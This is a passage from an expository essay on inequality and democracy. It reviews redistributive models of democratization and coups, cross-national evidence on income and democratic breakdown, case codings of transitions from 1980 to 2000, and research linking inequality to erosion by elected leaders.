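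But Grey's speech supports only half of the theory. In it, he also said that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted to end hopes for it. His reform, the 1832 Act, split a dangerous coalition of the middle class and workers by making concessions to the middle class, and the poor had no say over taxes for decades afterwards.

### Why democratization peaks at middling inequality

Inequality gives the poor more to gain from a revolution, which increases the pressure on the rich. It also means the rich would lose more to redistribution under democracy, which makes repression more attractive to them. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that dictatorships are most likely to become democracies when inequality is neither very low nor very high.

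The example shows how the turning points arise. The rich are again a tenth of the population, a revolution destroys half of national income, the poor think a promise has an even chance of being kept, and repression costs the rich 55% of their income.

| Share of income the rich receive | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | A revolution would make the poor worse off, so the rich keep power and concede nothing |
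| 50% to 56% | A revolution would pay, but a doubtful promise of redistribution is enough to prevent it |
| 56% to 65% | Only the vote will prevent a revolution, and it costs the rich less than repression does |
| Above 65% | The rich repress, because democracy would cost them more |

The democratic range is narrow and changes a lot with other conditions. It would vanish if promises were completely reliable, because the rich could always pay off the poor without giving them the vote. It would also vanish if repression cost the rich 40% of their income instead of 55%, because repression would already be cheaper than democracy at the level of inequality where promises stop working. Two countries with the same inequality can therefore have opposite outcomes. Even if the theory is right, a researcher may find no pattern across many countries without knowing what repression or revolution would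 cost in each.

Acemoglu and Robinson cite Singapore as an example of low inequality and little demand for democracy, and South Africa under apartheid, El Salvador and Guatemala as examples of high inequality and long repression. Singapore also had fast growth and strict limits on opposition, either of which might explain the low demand for democracy. In South Africa and Guatemala, racial rule had kept the majority from organizing, so repression was probably easy as well as attractive to those in power. The cases fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of inequality.

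### Why coups tempt the rich in unequal democracies

Once a country is a democracy, the rich may get a chance to retake power, for instance in an economic crisis when the army is on their side. A coup costs them a share of their income but saves them the taxes that the poor would have voted for. In the one-period model, the calculation is the same as for repression, so the thresholds are again 0.16, 0.49 and 0.83, as in the table. For a coup, however, inequality works in only one direction, because the rich gain more by ending a more unequal democracy.

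The poor can try to prevent a coup by offering lower taxes, but their promise isn't credible either, because the majority can raise taxes again once the threat has passed. Suppose a coup would cost the rich 30% of their income, and the poor have a 50% chance of keeping taxes at whatever rate they offer.

- At θ = 0.3, the coup costs more than the taxes. The poor can set any rate they like, and Acemoglu and Robinson call such a democracy fully consolidated.
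- At θ = 0.6, the poor can save democracy by cutting the tax from 56% to about 13%. The country keeps its elections, but the threat of a coup holds down what voters can ask for.
- At θ = 0.9, even an offer of no tax at all is not enough, because there is too great a risk that the poor will go back on it. The rich carry out the coup.

Salvador Allende, the socialist president of Chile, gave the armed forces bigger pay rises than civilians in equivalent grades, but the military still overthrew him in 1973. In El Salvador in the 1990s, parties representing the majority offered less redistribution because they feared provoking a coup, according to research by the political scientist Leonard Wantchekon that Acemoglu and Robinson cite.

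One-period figures understate the temptation of a coup, because a coup disrupts the economy for perhaps a year, while the tax savings continue until the poor next threaten to revolt. In the many-period version of the model, if the rich discount the future by about 5% a year and expect a serious threat of revolution one year in ten, the thresholds are about seven times as high. Even at θ = 0.3, a coup would then be worth a full year's income to the rich. Since coups in fairly equal democracies are very rare, something besides the tax bill must prevent them, such as a high risk of failure or an army that refuses to take part. The model is more useful for ranking countries by how tempting a coup is than for predicting when one will happen.

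Very unequal countries may switch back and forth between democracy and dictatorship, because the poor have a lot to gain from democracy and the rich have a lot to gain from ending it. Argentina made universal male suffrage effective in 1912, had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and returned to democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983. Giving poor people land or education could break the cycle by reducing the need for redistributive taxes later. But *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) warns that the rich may back a coup if they see such a reform coming, and gives Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

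### Boix and the mobility of wealth

Boix agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that democracy threatens the rich with taxes and that the threat grows with inequality. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012) explains that they disagree about dictatorships that are already fairly equal. Boix expects these to be the most likely to democratize, because he thinks any rise in inequality lowers the chance of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think they are unlikely to democratize because hardly anyone in them demands it.

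The two theories disagree about whether pressure for democracy depends on people being poor enough to revolt, and the top row of the first table shows why. In Boix's account, modest pressure should be enough to make the rich give way, because they would lose only 16% of their income in a democracy. The trigger is often an event that weakens the rich or reveals that they are weak, and the poor also need to organize in unions and parties. In the other theory, the rich have no reason to give up anything unless the poor can credibly threaten a revolution. They cannot do so here if a revolution destroys half of national income, because their own income would fall from 78 to 56. Both theories predict less democracy as inequality rises from moderate to high, so only evidence from fairly equal dictatorships can tell them apart.

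Boix also emphasizes how easily the rich can move their wealth. A landowner cannot take an estate abroad, but someone who holds money or shares can move them if taxes get too high. Voters who know this will choose a lower tax rate, so the rich will have less to fear from democracy. Suppose that in the middle row of the table the rich would move their capital abroad at any tax above 20%. Democracy would then cost them about 17% of their income instead of 49%, and they would repress only if repression cost them less than 17%.

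Acemoglu and Robinson reach a similar conclusion about land and give two further reasons for it. Unrest damages factories and businesses that depend on skilled staff more than it damages fields, so industrialists lose more than landowners do from repression and coups. Landowners are also more likely to rely on forced or tied labour, which a democracy would probably abolish. This second reason is close to Moore's argument about the Junkers, although for Moore the labour system mattered much more than taxes.

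Constitutions can protect the rich, just as mobile wealth can. Before General Pinochet gave up power in Chile, his government wrote electoral rules that gave extra weight to conservative rural areas. In South Africa, the African National Congress accepted limits on majority rule so that the white minority would agree to a transition. On this theory, such limits make democracy easier to establish and more secure, but it then does less for the poor.

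If the limit on taxes is too low, the poor have reason to revolt even when they can vote. With a 20% limit, a poor household in the middle row would have about 54 in a democracy and 56 after a revolution, so the rich would have to use repression to prevent one. The compromise works only if taxes in a democracy are low enough for the rich to accept and high enough to leave the poor better off than a revolution would.

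### The assumptions

All these results require the rich to be a minority. If they were more than half of the voters, the median voter would be rich and the tax would be zero, so the rich would have no reason to fear elections. The models also concern inequality between groups, which a country's overall Gini coefficient does not measure separately.

Each group also has to act together. Most people would rather let others take the risks of a revolution, so Acemoglu and Robinson assume that those who join one gain personally from it. They make a similar assumption about coups. In the basic model, repression always works and the army always obeys, but in Romania in December 1989 the army joined the demonstrators and the regime fell. Elites also split, because some of the rich may expect to do well under democracy or may fear the dictator more than the voters. The threat from the poor also depends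 on how much the rich need them as workers and soldiers, which automation could change.

The most doubtful assumption is that a poor majority sets the taxes. This depends on votes counting equally, money not buying influence, and people voting according to their income. Where politics divides people by religion or ethnicity, poor members of the largest group may vote with its rich members for taxes that fall mainly on the minority. If they do, a redistributive model of rich against poor will make the wrong predictions.

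Many dictatorships have not served the rich, although the argument that fear of redistribution blocks democracy assumes that they do. Dorsch and Maarek (2017), in *Democratization and the conditional dynamics of income distribution*, find that the Gini coefficients of autocracies since 1960 have ranged from about 20 to 75, with an average close to that of democracies. In a communist state the rich have already lost their property, so fear of redistribution cannot explain why the rulers don't hold elections.

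### Whether democracies redistribute more

The rich have less reason to fear democracies that do not take more from them. The broadest study of whether they do is *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2015), by a team including Acemoglu, Naidu and Robinson. In a summary that the website Naked Capitalism republished as *Can Democracy Help With Inequality?* (2014), they report that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16% in the long run, so a government that collected 20% of GDP would end up collecting about 23%. The result holds under several statistical methods and when they allow for war, unrest and education. They also find that under democracy more children attend secondary school and workers move out of farming faster.

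Democratization has a much weaker effect on inequality. Some measures show a fall afterward, but there is no consistent pattern. The data show nothing as large as the fall in the middle row of the first table, where democracy reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to about 0.26. This may be partly because inequality statistics are much worse than tax statistics. But higher taxes also need not fall on the rich, and governments can spend the money on things that benefit everyone or mainly the middle class.

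Acemoglu and colleagues suggest three reasons why democracy might leave inequality unchanged. Rich people may capture the government by other means. The middle class may hold the decisive votes and use them for its own benefit. Or democracy may open up careers and businesses to people whom the old regime excluded, some of whom then become much richer than the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues also find some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratization where land ownership is very unequal, where the economy has already moved well beyond farming, or where the middle class is not much richer than the poor.

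An average of roughly zero can also hide opposite changes. Dorsch and Maarek find that between 1960 and 2010, very unequal autocracies became more equal after democratizing, while very equal ones became less equal. The pattern remains when they leave out the formerly communist countries. Extreme values often drift back towards the average without any political cause, but Dorsch and Maarek conclude from placebo tests that this does not explain the result.

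These findings fit the redistributive models better, since inequality falls in the countries where the rich should have the most to fear from democracy. But the change is about the same size whether Dorsch and Maarek measure incomes before or after taxes and transfers, so it seems to come mostly from what people earn. Unequal countries that democratized invested more in public services and state capacity, and equal ones opened up their markets. So the rich in an unequal dictatorship may be right to expect a smaller share of income under democracy, though taxes of the kind Meltzer and Richard describe would not be the main cause.

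Their theory has also done badly at predicting which democracies redistribute more. Gouveia and Masia's *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* followed the American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little sign that the more unequal ones redistributed more. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro's *Inequality and the Size of Government* (2017) notes that other studies often reject the prediction too. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that such comparisons can mislead because redistribution itself reduces inequality. Sweden is equal today partly because of decades of high taxes and egalitarian wage policies, so it appears in these comparisons as an equal country that redistributes a lot.

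They also have a reason to expect weak results from surviving democracies. If heavy taxes provoke coups, the democracies that last will include many where voters hold back, as the majority parties apparently did in El Salvador. The rich may also respond to losing formal power by spending more on lobbying and other kinds of influence. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, show that this can partly or fully cancel the effect of giving everyone the vote. Both arguments are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because a democracy that redistributes little could be one where voters fear a coup, one where the rich have bought influence, or one where voters never wanted much redistribution.

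## Evidence on inequality, transitions and overthrown democracies

If the redistributive models are right, the rich should overthrow unequal democracies more often than equal ones. The models' predictions about dictatorships differ. Tests of these ideas have to account for national income first, because unequal countries are often also poor, and poor democracies have collapsed far more often than rich ones.

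### Income and the survival of democracies

Lipset's 1959 comparison left open whether wealth helps create democracies or only helps existing ones last. To separate the two possibilities, Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year between 1950 and 1990 and calculated how often each type of regime ended at different levels of income per head. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. They excluded six countries that got at least half of their income from oil.

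| Income per head | Dictatorships that became democracies, per year | Democracies that broke down, per year | Expected life of a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 8 years |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 18 years |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 26 years |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 30 years |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 54 years |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 113 years |
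| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 121 years |
| Above $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% | No breakdowns |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, whose income per head was $6,055 in 1975, or roughly $18,000 at today's US prices. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years and none fell. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell. Argentina was unusual, since it accounts for four of the nine breakdowns at incomes above $3,000. In *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, the sociologist Lane Kenworthy puts the threshold at a GDP of $10,000 per head and says that established democracies above it have hardly ever fallen.

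The pattern is less clear for dictatorships. They ended more often as incomes rose to about $6,000, but some, including Singapore and East Germany, lasted for years at higher incomes. Przeworski and Limongi conclude that development does little to create democracies. Rich democracies accumulate because democracies survive in rich countries, whatever caused them to arise there. Above $5,000, dictatorships ended at a rate of 5.7% a year and democracies at 0.23%. If those rates continued indefinitely, the share of democracies among these countries would settle at about 96% (0.057/(0.057 + 0.0023)).

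They use Taiwan to show how easily development can be credited with a transition it may not have caused. Taiwan grew rich under a dictatorship and held its first contested presidential election in the mid-1990s. But a dictatorship with a constant 2% risk of ending each year would have had about an even chance of ending between 1961 and 1995, even without growth. Other researchers doubt that transitions are so random. When Epstein, Bates and colleagues added a middle category of partial democracies in *Democratic Transitions* (2005), they found that the older view held up well and that dictatorships do tend to democratize as incomes rise.

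Economic crises were dangerous mainly for poor democracies. In countries with incomes under $2,000, there were 107 years in which a democracy's economy stagnated or shrank, and 12 of those democracies fell the following year. Above $7,000, there were also 107 such years, and no democracy fell.

Przeworski and Limongi suggest an explanation that resembles the coup calculation in the redistributive models. Political groups can accept their share of national income under democracy or fight for a dictatorship that would give the winner all of it. Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so winning is worth less in a rich country. A rich country also takes longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys. If this is right, wealth can protect even a very unequal democracy, because the rich have less reason to risk a coup over taxes they can afford.

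They deliberately left income distribution out of their analysis, so their figures cannot show whether inequality adds to the danger at a given income.

### The dispute over income

Countries that are both rich and democratic may have become so for the same historical reasons. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, for example, but that comparison cannot show whether Colombia would become more democratic if it grew richer. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) therefore compared each country with itself over time. They gave each country its own constant, called a fixed effect, which accounts for anything about the country that did not change during the period, such as its colonial history.

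The study used data at five-year intervals for 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, and a democracy score from 0 to 1. In the usual comparison across countries, doubling a country's income is associated with a score about 0.05 higher five years later and about 0.17 higher in the long run. With fixed effects, the five-year figure drops to 0.007, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study also examined changes in income that politics was unlikely to have caused, such as those from growth in a country's trading partners, and again found no effect on democracy.

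The correlation between income and democracy does appear over 500 years. Acemoglu and colleagues think countries took different paths at a few critical junctures, above all European colonization, and that some of these paths led to both prosperity and democracy. In a companion paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, they apply the same approach to regime changes and conclude that high income does not prevent democracies from collapsing. This conclusion contradicts Przeworski and Limongi's explanation, though Przeworski and Limongi's count of breakdowns is still valid.

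The objection has drawn several replies. Erich Gundlach and Martin Paldam argue in *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* that the method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant. Fixed effects discard every lasting difference between countries, so a country that was rich and democratic throughout adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if its wealth kept it democratic. Heid, Langer and Larch (2012), in *Income and democracy*, used a method better suited to slow-changing variables and found a significant positive link in up to 150 countries. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* also reports significant effects, but they differ between former colonies and other countries.

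The safest conclusion is that wealth predicts very well whether a democracy will survive, but researchers dispute whether it causes survival. Research on inequality has had the same difficulty establishing cause, and its data are worse.

### Capital's share and the survival of democracies

The best-known evidence that inequality endangers democracies comes from *Inequality and Democracy* (2009), by the political scientist Christian Houle. Houle covered 1960 to 2000 and separately estimated how inequality changes the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and the chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship. He measured inequality by capital's share of income in manufacturing, the part that goes to owners instead of workers.

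This measure suits the redistributive models, which are about conflict between people who own capital and people who work for a living. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves recommend labour's share of income as a measure of the gap between rich and poor. It is also available for far more countries and years than comparable Gini coefficients. But it covers only one sector, ignores taxes and benefits, and counts a chief executive's salary as wages.

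Houle found that democracies were more likely to break down where capital's share was higher. He found no effect on democratization, whereas Boix expected it to become steadily less likely as inequality rose, and Acemoglu and Robinson expected it to be most likely at middling inequality.

Houle argues that inequality in a dictatorship strengthens both the poor's demand for democracy and the rich's resistance to it, and these effects can cancel out, while in a democracy it only makes a coup more tempting. He adds that the models cover only transitions forced from below.

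Haggard and Kaufman repeated his analysis with other measures of inequality. Gini coefficients also predicted democratic breakdown, both for the whole period and for 1980 to 2000, but unequal land ownership did not. Land may matter more than income for democratization. Ben Ansell and David Samuels found that unequal landholding made democratization less likely, while unequal incomes made it more likely.

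Houle pointed out that most of the poor democracies that have lasted, such as India, Costa Rica and Mauritius, are fairly equal. But some of them may be equal because they are democracies. According to Knutsen (2015), in *Reinvestigating the Reciprocal Relationship between Democracy and Income Inequality*, Mauritius was very unequal when British rule ended in 1968. Sugar planters of European descent were 1–2% of the population but received much of the national income. Elected governments then expanded schooling and health care, introduced progressive taxes, and used revenue from sugar to build up a textile industry that employed many poor women. Between 1965 and 1987 the Gini coefficient fell from 0.50 to 0.37. Because the fall in inequality came later, it cannot explain how Mauritian democracy survived its most unequal years.

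### What drove the transitions of 1980–2000

A correlation between inequality and regime change would not show that anyone was fighting over redistribution, so Haggard and Kaufman looked for such conflict case by case. They examined every democratization and every democratic breakdown between 1980 and 2000 in two widely used datasets. One, by José Antonio Cheibub and colleagues, is a yes-or-no coding of the kind described earlier. The other, Polity, scores countries from −10 to 10, and Haggard and Kaufman treated a score of 6 as the threshold for democracy. For each case, they wrote a short history of the decisions that ended the old regime and asked regional specialists to review their judgments.

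They coded a democratization as the result of redistributive conflict if it met two conditions:

- poor people, or unions, parties and other groups that represented them, mobilized over economic grievances and threatened the rulers' hold on power;
- the rulers then gave way, apparently because repression was becoming too costly.

The rules favoured the theory. A conflict could count as redistributive even if the protesters had other grievances or richer people joined them, and ethnic or regional conflicts counted if they were partly about economic inequality. Even so, redistributive conflict played a part in only 36 of the 65 transitions in the yes-or-no dataset (55%) and 33 of the 57 in Polity (58%).

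Many of these cases were doubtful. In Niger, General Ali Saibou gave up power after protests against austerity, but the protesters were mainly students and members of a union of 39,000 civil servants. They were defending jobs and benefits that most people in Niger did not have. Only about 6% of school-age children were in the education system that the student organization represented. Elsewhere, pressure from foreign donors may have been decisive. In the Baltic states, people of all classes demonstrated for independence from the Soviet Union.

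Redistributive conflict appears in 29% of the transitions in the yes-or-no dataset if all the doubtful cases are moved to the other category. For Polity, Haggard and Kaufman report about 31%, but moving the 13 doubtful cases they list would give 35%. In *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change*, Haggard, Kaufman and Teo (2016) extended the coding to 2008 with an updated dataset. Under the generous rules, redistributive conflict appears in 53% of 79 transitions in one dataset and 49% of 73 in the other.

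In the remaining cases, rulers lost or gave up power without much pressure from the poor. American troops removed the governments of Grenada and Panama. In Paraguay in 1989, the dictator Alfredo Stroessner's second-in-command overthrew him and called elections. In Mexico, the main challenge to the ruling party came from business leaders and a conservative party that wanted less redistribution. Other rulers allowed elections because they expected to keep control. Turkey's generals crushed the radical left and right, then banned most of the new parties and gave themselves a veto over important policies.

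The redistributive models explain little about these transitions. They also poorly explain some of the transitions in which the poor did mobilize. Of the transitions in the most unequal third of countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, 75% involved redistributive conflict, compared with 45% in the most equal third. Boix expected the rich in very unequal countries to choose repression, as did Acemoglu and Robinson, but in these cases the rich gave way. However, Haggard and Kaufman examined only regimes that changed, so their coding cannot show how many unequal dictatorships put down similar protests.

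### How democracies fell

Democratic breakdowns are a better test, because in all the models elites bring them about to stop or prevent redistribution. Haggard and Kaufman found that elites did this in 4 of the 19 breakdowns in the yes-or-no dataset: Bolivia and Turkey in 1980, Burundi in 1996 and Fiji in 2000.

In three others, the conflict was over redistribution, but populists on the opposite side took power. Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, seized power in Ghana in 1981 with the support of unions, radical students and left-wing movements, and put some of their representatives on his ruling council. The other two takeovers were in Suriname in 1980 and Ecuador in 2000.

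The other 12 breakdowns had no significant conflict between rich and poor over redistribution. The Polity data support the theory more. Elites acted against redistribution in 8 of the 20 breakdowns, populists acted in 2, and the other 10 had no such conflict.

Bolivia comes closest to the model. After a long dictatorship ended in 1978, militant miners' unions fought conservative politicians and business interests over economic policy. In 1980 the left-wing candidate Hernán Siles won an election. On 17 July, before he could take office, right-wing officers under General Luis García Meza overthrew the acting president, Lidia Gueiler. Workers' protests brought down the new dictatorship two years later.

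Peru was also very unequal, but its democracy ended differently. In April 1992 the elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress and began to rule by decree, with the army's support. Hyperinflation had wrecked the economy, and the government was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. Some business leaders opposed Fujimori at first because they thought an open dictatorship would hurt the economy. The poor largely supported him. In one survey from that year, almost 76% of people on low incomes approved of his plan to change the constitution. The unions and left-wing parties objected, but the economic collapse had left them weak and unpopular.

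By capital's share, Bolivia and Peru were both in the most unequal third of countries. A statistical study of breakdown would therefore count Peru as evidence for the theory just as much as Bolivia, even though the rich did not plan Fujimori's takeover and the poor did not resist it. Of the 15 breakdowns with data on capital's share, seven came from the most unequal third of countries and three from the most equal third, which is roughly the pattern Houle reports. But elites acted to stop redistribution in only two of the seven, Bolivia and Burundi. In Burundi, a Tutsi minority that controlled the army and the economy was in conflict with a poorer Hutu majority. None of the three measures that Haggard and Kaufman use captures inequality between ethnic groups, which Houle examined in a later study.

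The four high-inequality cases without redistributive conflict were Peru, Nigeria, Thailand and Sierra Leone. In Nigeria, falling oil revenue set politicians, officers and businessmen against each other, and the army took over after a corrupt election in 1983. In Thailand, officers resented attempts by elected politicians to control military spending.

Most of the 19 countries were poor and had a history of coups. In the year democracy ended, their income averaged $980 per head and their economies were shrinking by 1.6% on average. At least 13 had experienced a coup in the previous ten years. Many were also barely democratic. Eight had a Polity score below 6 the year before democracy ended, including Bolivia, which scored −4.

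Starting the period in 1980 may understate the role of redistribution, because it leaves out the coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile and Uruguay in 1973, and Argentina in 1976, which had inspired an earlier generation of theories about elites and popular movements. A coup can also prevent redistribution that nobody has yet openly demanded, and such cases are hard to identify in the historical record. Haggard and Kaufman did count coups meant to keep redistributive parties from taking office, but they found no strong party or movement of the poor in most of the remaining countries.

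### Tests that allow for reverse causation

If democracy reduces inequality, democracies will tend to be more equal even if inequality doesn't harm them. Knutsen tried to separate democracy's effect on inequality from inequality's effect on democracy, using about 3,000 yearly observations from 120 countries. His main measure of inequality was the share of manufacturing income that goes to wages rather than capital.

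A simple analysis shows a small but statistically significant link between the wage share and democracy. An increase in the wage share from 20% to 60%, a huge change, is associated with a rise in democracy of less than 4% of the scale.

Knutsen then used system GMM (generalized method of moments), which allows for the fact that a country's level of democracy depends on its level the year before. It also replaces current inequality with the part that earlier data can predict, because this year's political change may affect this year's wages but cannot have affected wages several years ago. This step assumes that earlier inequality affects democracy now only through current inequality. The method estimates one equation for changes and another for levels, because changes alone contain little information when both inequality and democracy move slowly.

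The link largely disappeared when Knutsen ran ten versions of the analysis on the yearly data, five with system GMM and five with a related method that uses only changes. Six gave a positive estimate and four a negative one. Only one estimate was statistically significant, and that version failed a standard check on the method. He also found mostly null results when he used Gini coefficients or other democracy scores, and no sign that democracy does best at moderate inequality. When he filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates, a few versions suggested that equality helps democracy, but others did not.

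These tests concern a country's level of democracy. To study breakdown, Knutsen used Houle's approach and reproduced Houle's finding with the same measures of inequality and democracy. But the finding was significant only in models that allowed for differences between individual years, which cut the sample roughly in half, and it never came close to significance with Gini coefficients. Knutsen's breakdown models do not correct for reverse causation, because the versions that would have done so failed to produce an estimate. He shows that Houle's result is fragile, but not that inequality has no effect on survival.

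He also found some evidence of causation in the other direction. In several models, a change from full autocracy to full democracy raised the wage share by about six percentage points, though Gini coefficients did not clearly improve.

Newer work has not settled the matter. A Stats and Society blog post, *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, compares three democracy scores with the income shares of the top 1% and top 0.1% and with the wealth share of the top 1%. Countries with high top income shares are less democratic, but within countries over time the results are mixed and the effects tiny. Nearly all of the system GMM results are null. Wealth concentration has no significant link with democracy even in the simple comparison between countries. The post also cites a 2025 working paper that found "no discernible net effect of inequality on democracy". *Democratization and inequality* (Ille,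 Risso and Sanchez Carrera, 2017), a study of 34 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports a relationship that changes direction as inequality rises. Rau and Stokes also find a link with inequality, but they study democratic erosion rather than transitions or overthrow.

### Why the studies disagree

How countries rank on inequality often depends on which measure researchers use. Knutsen finds that the correlation between the wage share and the Gini coefficient is −0.38 for incomes after taxes and benefits, and only −0.08 for incomes before them. It would be close to −1 if the two measured the same thing. Even among Gini coefficients from different sources, correlations range from 0.42 to 0.94. Nigeria in 1983 was in the most unequal third of countries by capital's share and the most equal third by Gini coefficient.

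The data are also most likely to be missing for the poor, weak states where most breakdowns happen. Countries that report wage shares are about twice as rich on average as those that do not, and considerably more democratic.

Breakdowns are also rare. Przeworski and Limongi's data contain 39 in 1,611 years of democratic rule. If half of those years were in unequal countries, and inequality raised the yearly risk of breakdown from 2% to 3%, there would be about 24 breakdowns in the unequal countries and 16 in the others. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, so a standard significance test would detect the difference only about one time in four. A null result is therefore compatible with inequality raising the risk of breakdown by half.

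With so few cases, the results also depend heavily on which ones a dataset includes. For 1980 to 2000, the yes-or-no dataset lists 19 breakdowns and Polity lists 20, but only nine appear in both, according to Haggard, Kaufman and Teo's comparison. Bolivia's 1980 coup, the clearest example of the redistributive theory, is missing from Polity's list because Bolivia was not coded as a democracy in Polity at the time.

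Studies that follow countries over time face a further problem. Inequality usually changes slowly within a country, so most of the variation is between countries, and country fixed effects remove it. Comparisons between countries keep that variation but mix up the effects of inequality with those of history, geography and other national differences.

Controlling for national income can also mislead. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that inequality may harm democracy indirectly, even without a conflict over taxes, by slowing growth and leaving the state too poor and ineffective to cope with a crisis or restrain its army. Researchers who compare only countries with similar incomes would miss much of this effect, but if they ignored income, they would attribute to inequality damage that poverty causes for other reasons.

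## Inequality and erosion by elected leaders

In the redistributive models, the rich overthrow an unequal democracy because they fear the taxes that poor voters will choose. Erosion instead starts with a leader who wins an election, often with many poor supporters, and then gradually weakens the courts, the press and the election authorities. Voters could stop this at the next election, but many tolerate it. Inequality might make them more tolerant, even if the rich take no part. Alberto Fujimori's takeover in Peru, which poor Peruvians largely supported, fits this account better than the idea of a coup by the rich.

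### Why voters might tolerate erosion

The explanation starts with people whose pay stagnates while others grow rich. They may decide that the economy is unfair and that legislatures, courts and government agencies work for somebody else. *Economic Inequality and Democratic Support*, a study of 40 democracies co-written by the political scientist Byunghwan Son, found that support for democracy was lower in more unequal countries among all social classes, though the drop was slightly smaller among the poor. This is close to the opposite of what the redistributive models imply, which is that poor people in an unequal country should value democracy highly because they have much to gain from the vote. Simon Bienstman, Svenja Hense and Markus Gangl, writing for The Loop, also argue that income inequality threatens democracy by lowering trust in political institutions.

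Distrust helps a leader who wants to take over a court, because he can tell his supporters that the court was already corrupt and that they are losing very little. Hostility between parties also helps him, because his supporters may dislike what he is doing to the judges but still prefer it to a victory by a party they despise.

Suppose a voter who supports the leader would lose V if the leader damaged the country's institutions, and D if the other party won. She stays loyal as long as D is greater than V. If V is 10 and D is 6, she abandons the leader. She stays if hostility toward the other party raises D to 12, or if cynicism about institutions lowers V to 5. Inequality can have both effects. A politician can turn economic resentment against the rich, or against migrants and minorities, and portray the other party as serving that group. Rau and Stokes cite research on Poland and Turkey,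 where leaders used long-standing inequality to divide voters in this way.

Erosion also requires a leader who wants to weaken the institutions. In a 2022 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Thomas Carothers and Benjamin Press argue that the usual explanations of backsliding, including polarization, do not hold up across a wide range of cases, and that leaders' own antidemocratic projects matter more. They describe three kinds of project, and only one, which they call grievance-fueled illiberalism, closely matches the account above.

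### The link across 92 democracies

In a study published in December 2024, Rau and Stokes tested whether unequal democracies are more likely to be in a period of erosion. The study covers 92 countries from 1995 to 2020 and excludes democracies that fell to coups. It has 1,922 observations, each covering one country in one year. About 9% of them fall within the 23 periods of erosion, which occurred in 22 countries.

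Their simplest model uses only the Gini coefficient for incomes after taxes and transfers, on the scale of 0 to 100:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

Here p is the probability that a country is eroding in a given year, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Sweden's Gini coefficient of 26.4 gives a value of −3.17, or odds of about 0.042 and a probability of 4%. For the United States, at 38.4, Rau and Stokes report 8.4% (the rounded coefficients here give 8.6%). They report 31% for South Africa. It is the most unequal democracy in the data, so the equation can't be relied on for higher levels of inequality. Ten more points on the Gini coefficient roughly double the odds, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 2.7 times.

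These percentages are the chances that a country is in a spell of erosion in a given year. The average spell lasts nine years, so an 8.4% chance of being in one corresponds to only about a 1% chance per year that a new one begins. Most countries as unequal as the United States are not experiencing erosion in most years.

Rau and Stokes then added other variables. National income had sharply separated safe from unsafe democracies in the age of coups, but here it made no visible difference at first. It came close to statistical significance once they also included the calendar year. Even then, raising a typical country's inequality from the median to the 75th percentile increased its risk of erosion more than twice as much as lowering its income from the median to the 25th.

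The odds of erosion also rose with the calendar year, by about 20% annually. Rau and Stokes take this as a sign that leaders learn from one another. Hugo Chávez pushed through a constitution in 1999 that gave Venezuela's president enormous powers, and Rafael Correa did much the same in Ecuador in 2007, as did Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2009. But a variable for the year picks up anything else that changed in many countries at once, such as the spread of social media or a shift in how strictly experts rate governments.

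The model uses inequality, income and year, and it distinguishes eroding countries from others fairly well. For a randomly chosen pair of observations, one of each kind, it assigns the higher risk to the eroding country about four times in five, compared with half the time for guessing.

The result does not depend on using the Gini coefficient to measure inequality. Rau and Stokes ran twelve further models with the shares of income and wealth that go to the top 1%, the top 10% and the bottom half. Erosion was more common where the top shares were larger and the bottom half's share was smaller. Eleven of the twelve estimates were statistically significant, and the other fell just short of significance. The wealth share of the top 1% predicted erosion slightly better than the other measures.

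Rau and Stokes found that the age of a democracy gave no protection against erosion, even when they left out the United States, the oldest one. The quality of the bureaucracy had no consistent effect either. The physician Kevin Fiscella questioned how few variables they had used. In *Reply to Fiscella*, Rau and Stokes (2025) added that they had also tried corruption, with results much like those for bureaucratic quality.

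A more demanding test uses country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself. Inequality remained a significant predictor, so countries tended to erode in their more unequal years, after allowing for the general upward trend. But countries that never eroded contribute no information to this type of model, so the finding rests on at most 22 countries.

### Polarization as one path

If inequality causes erosion by making partisans hate each other, its effect should shrink when a model includes partisan hostility. Rau and Stokes tested this with V-Dem's rating of how strongly supporters of rival parties dislike one another. Hostility predicted erosion and was higher in unequal countries, but inequality still predicted erosion in the same model. A model with only hostility and year ranked 83% of pairs correctly, and adding the Gini coefficient raised this to 88%.

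This suggests a second route, perhaps through distrust. In terms of the voter's comparison, inequality may lower V as well as raise D. The evidence for this is indirect, because Rau and Stokes did not include a measure of trust. Controlling for polarization is also tricky, because leaders who attack the courts usually stir up hostility as well, so some polarization is probably a result of erosion. The ratings come from V-Dem's experts, who may rate a country worse on both polarization and erosion when its politics alarm them.

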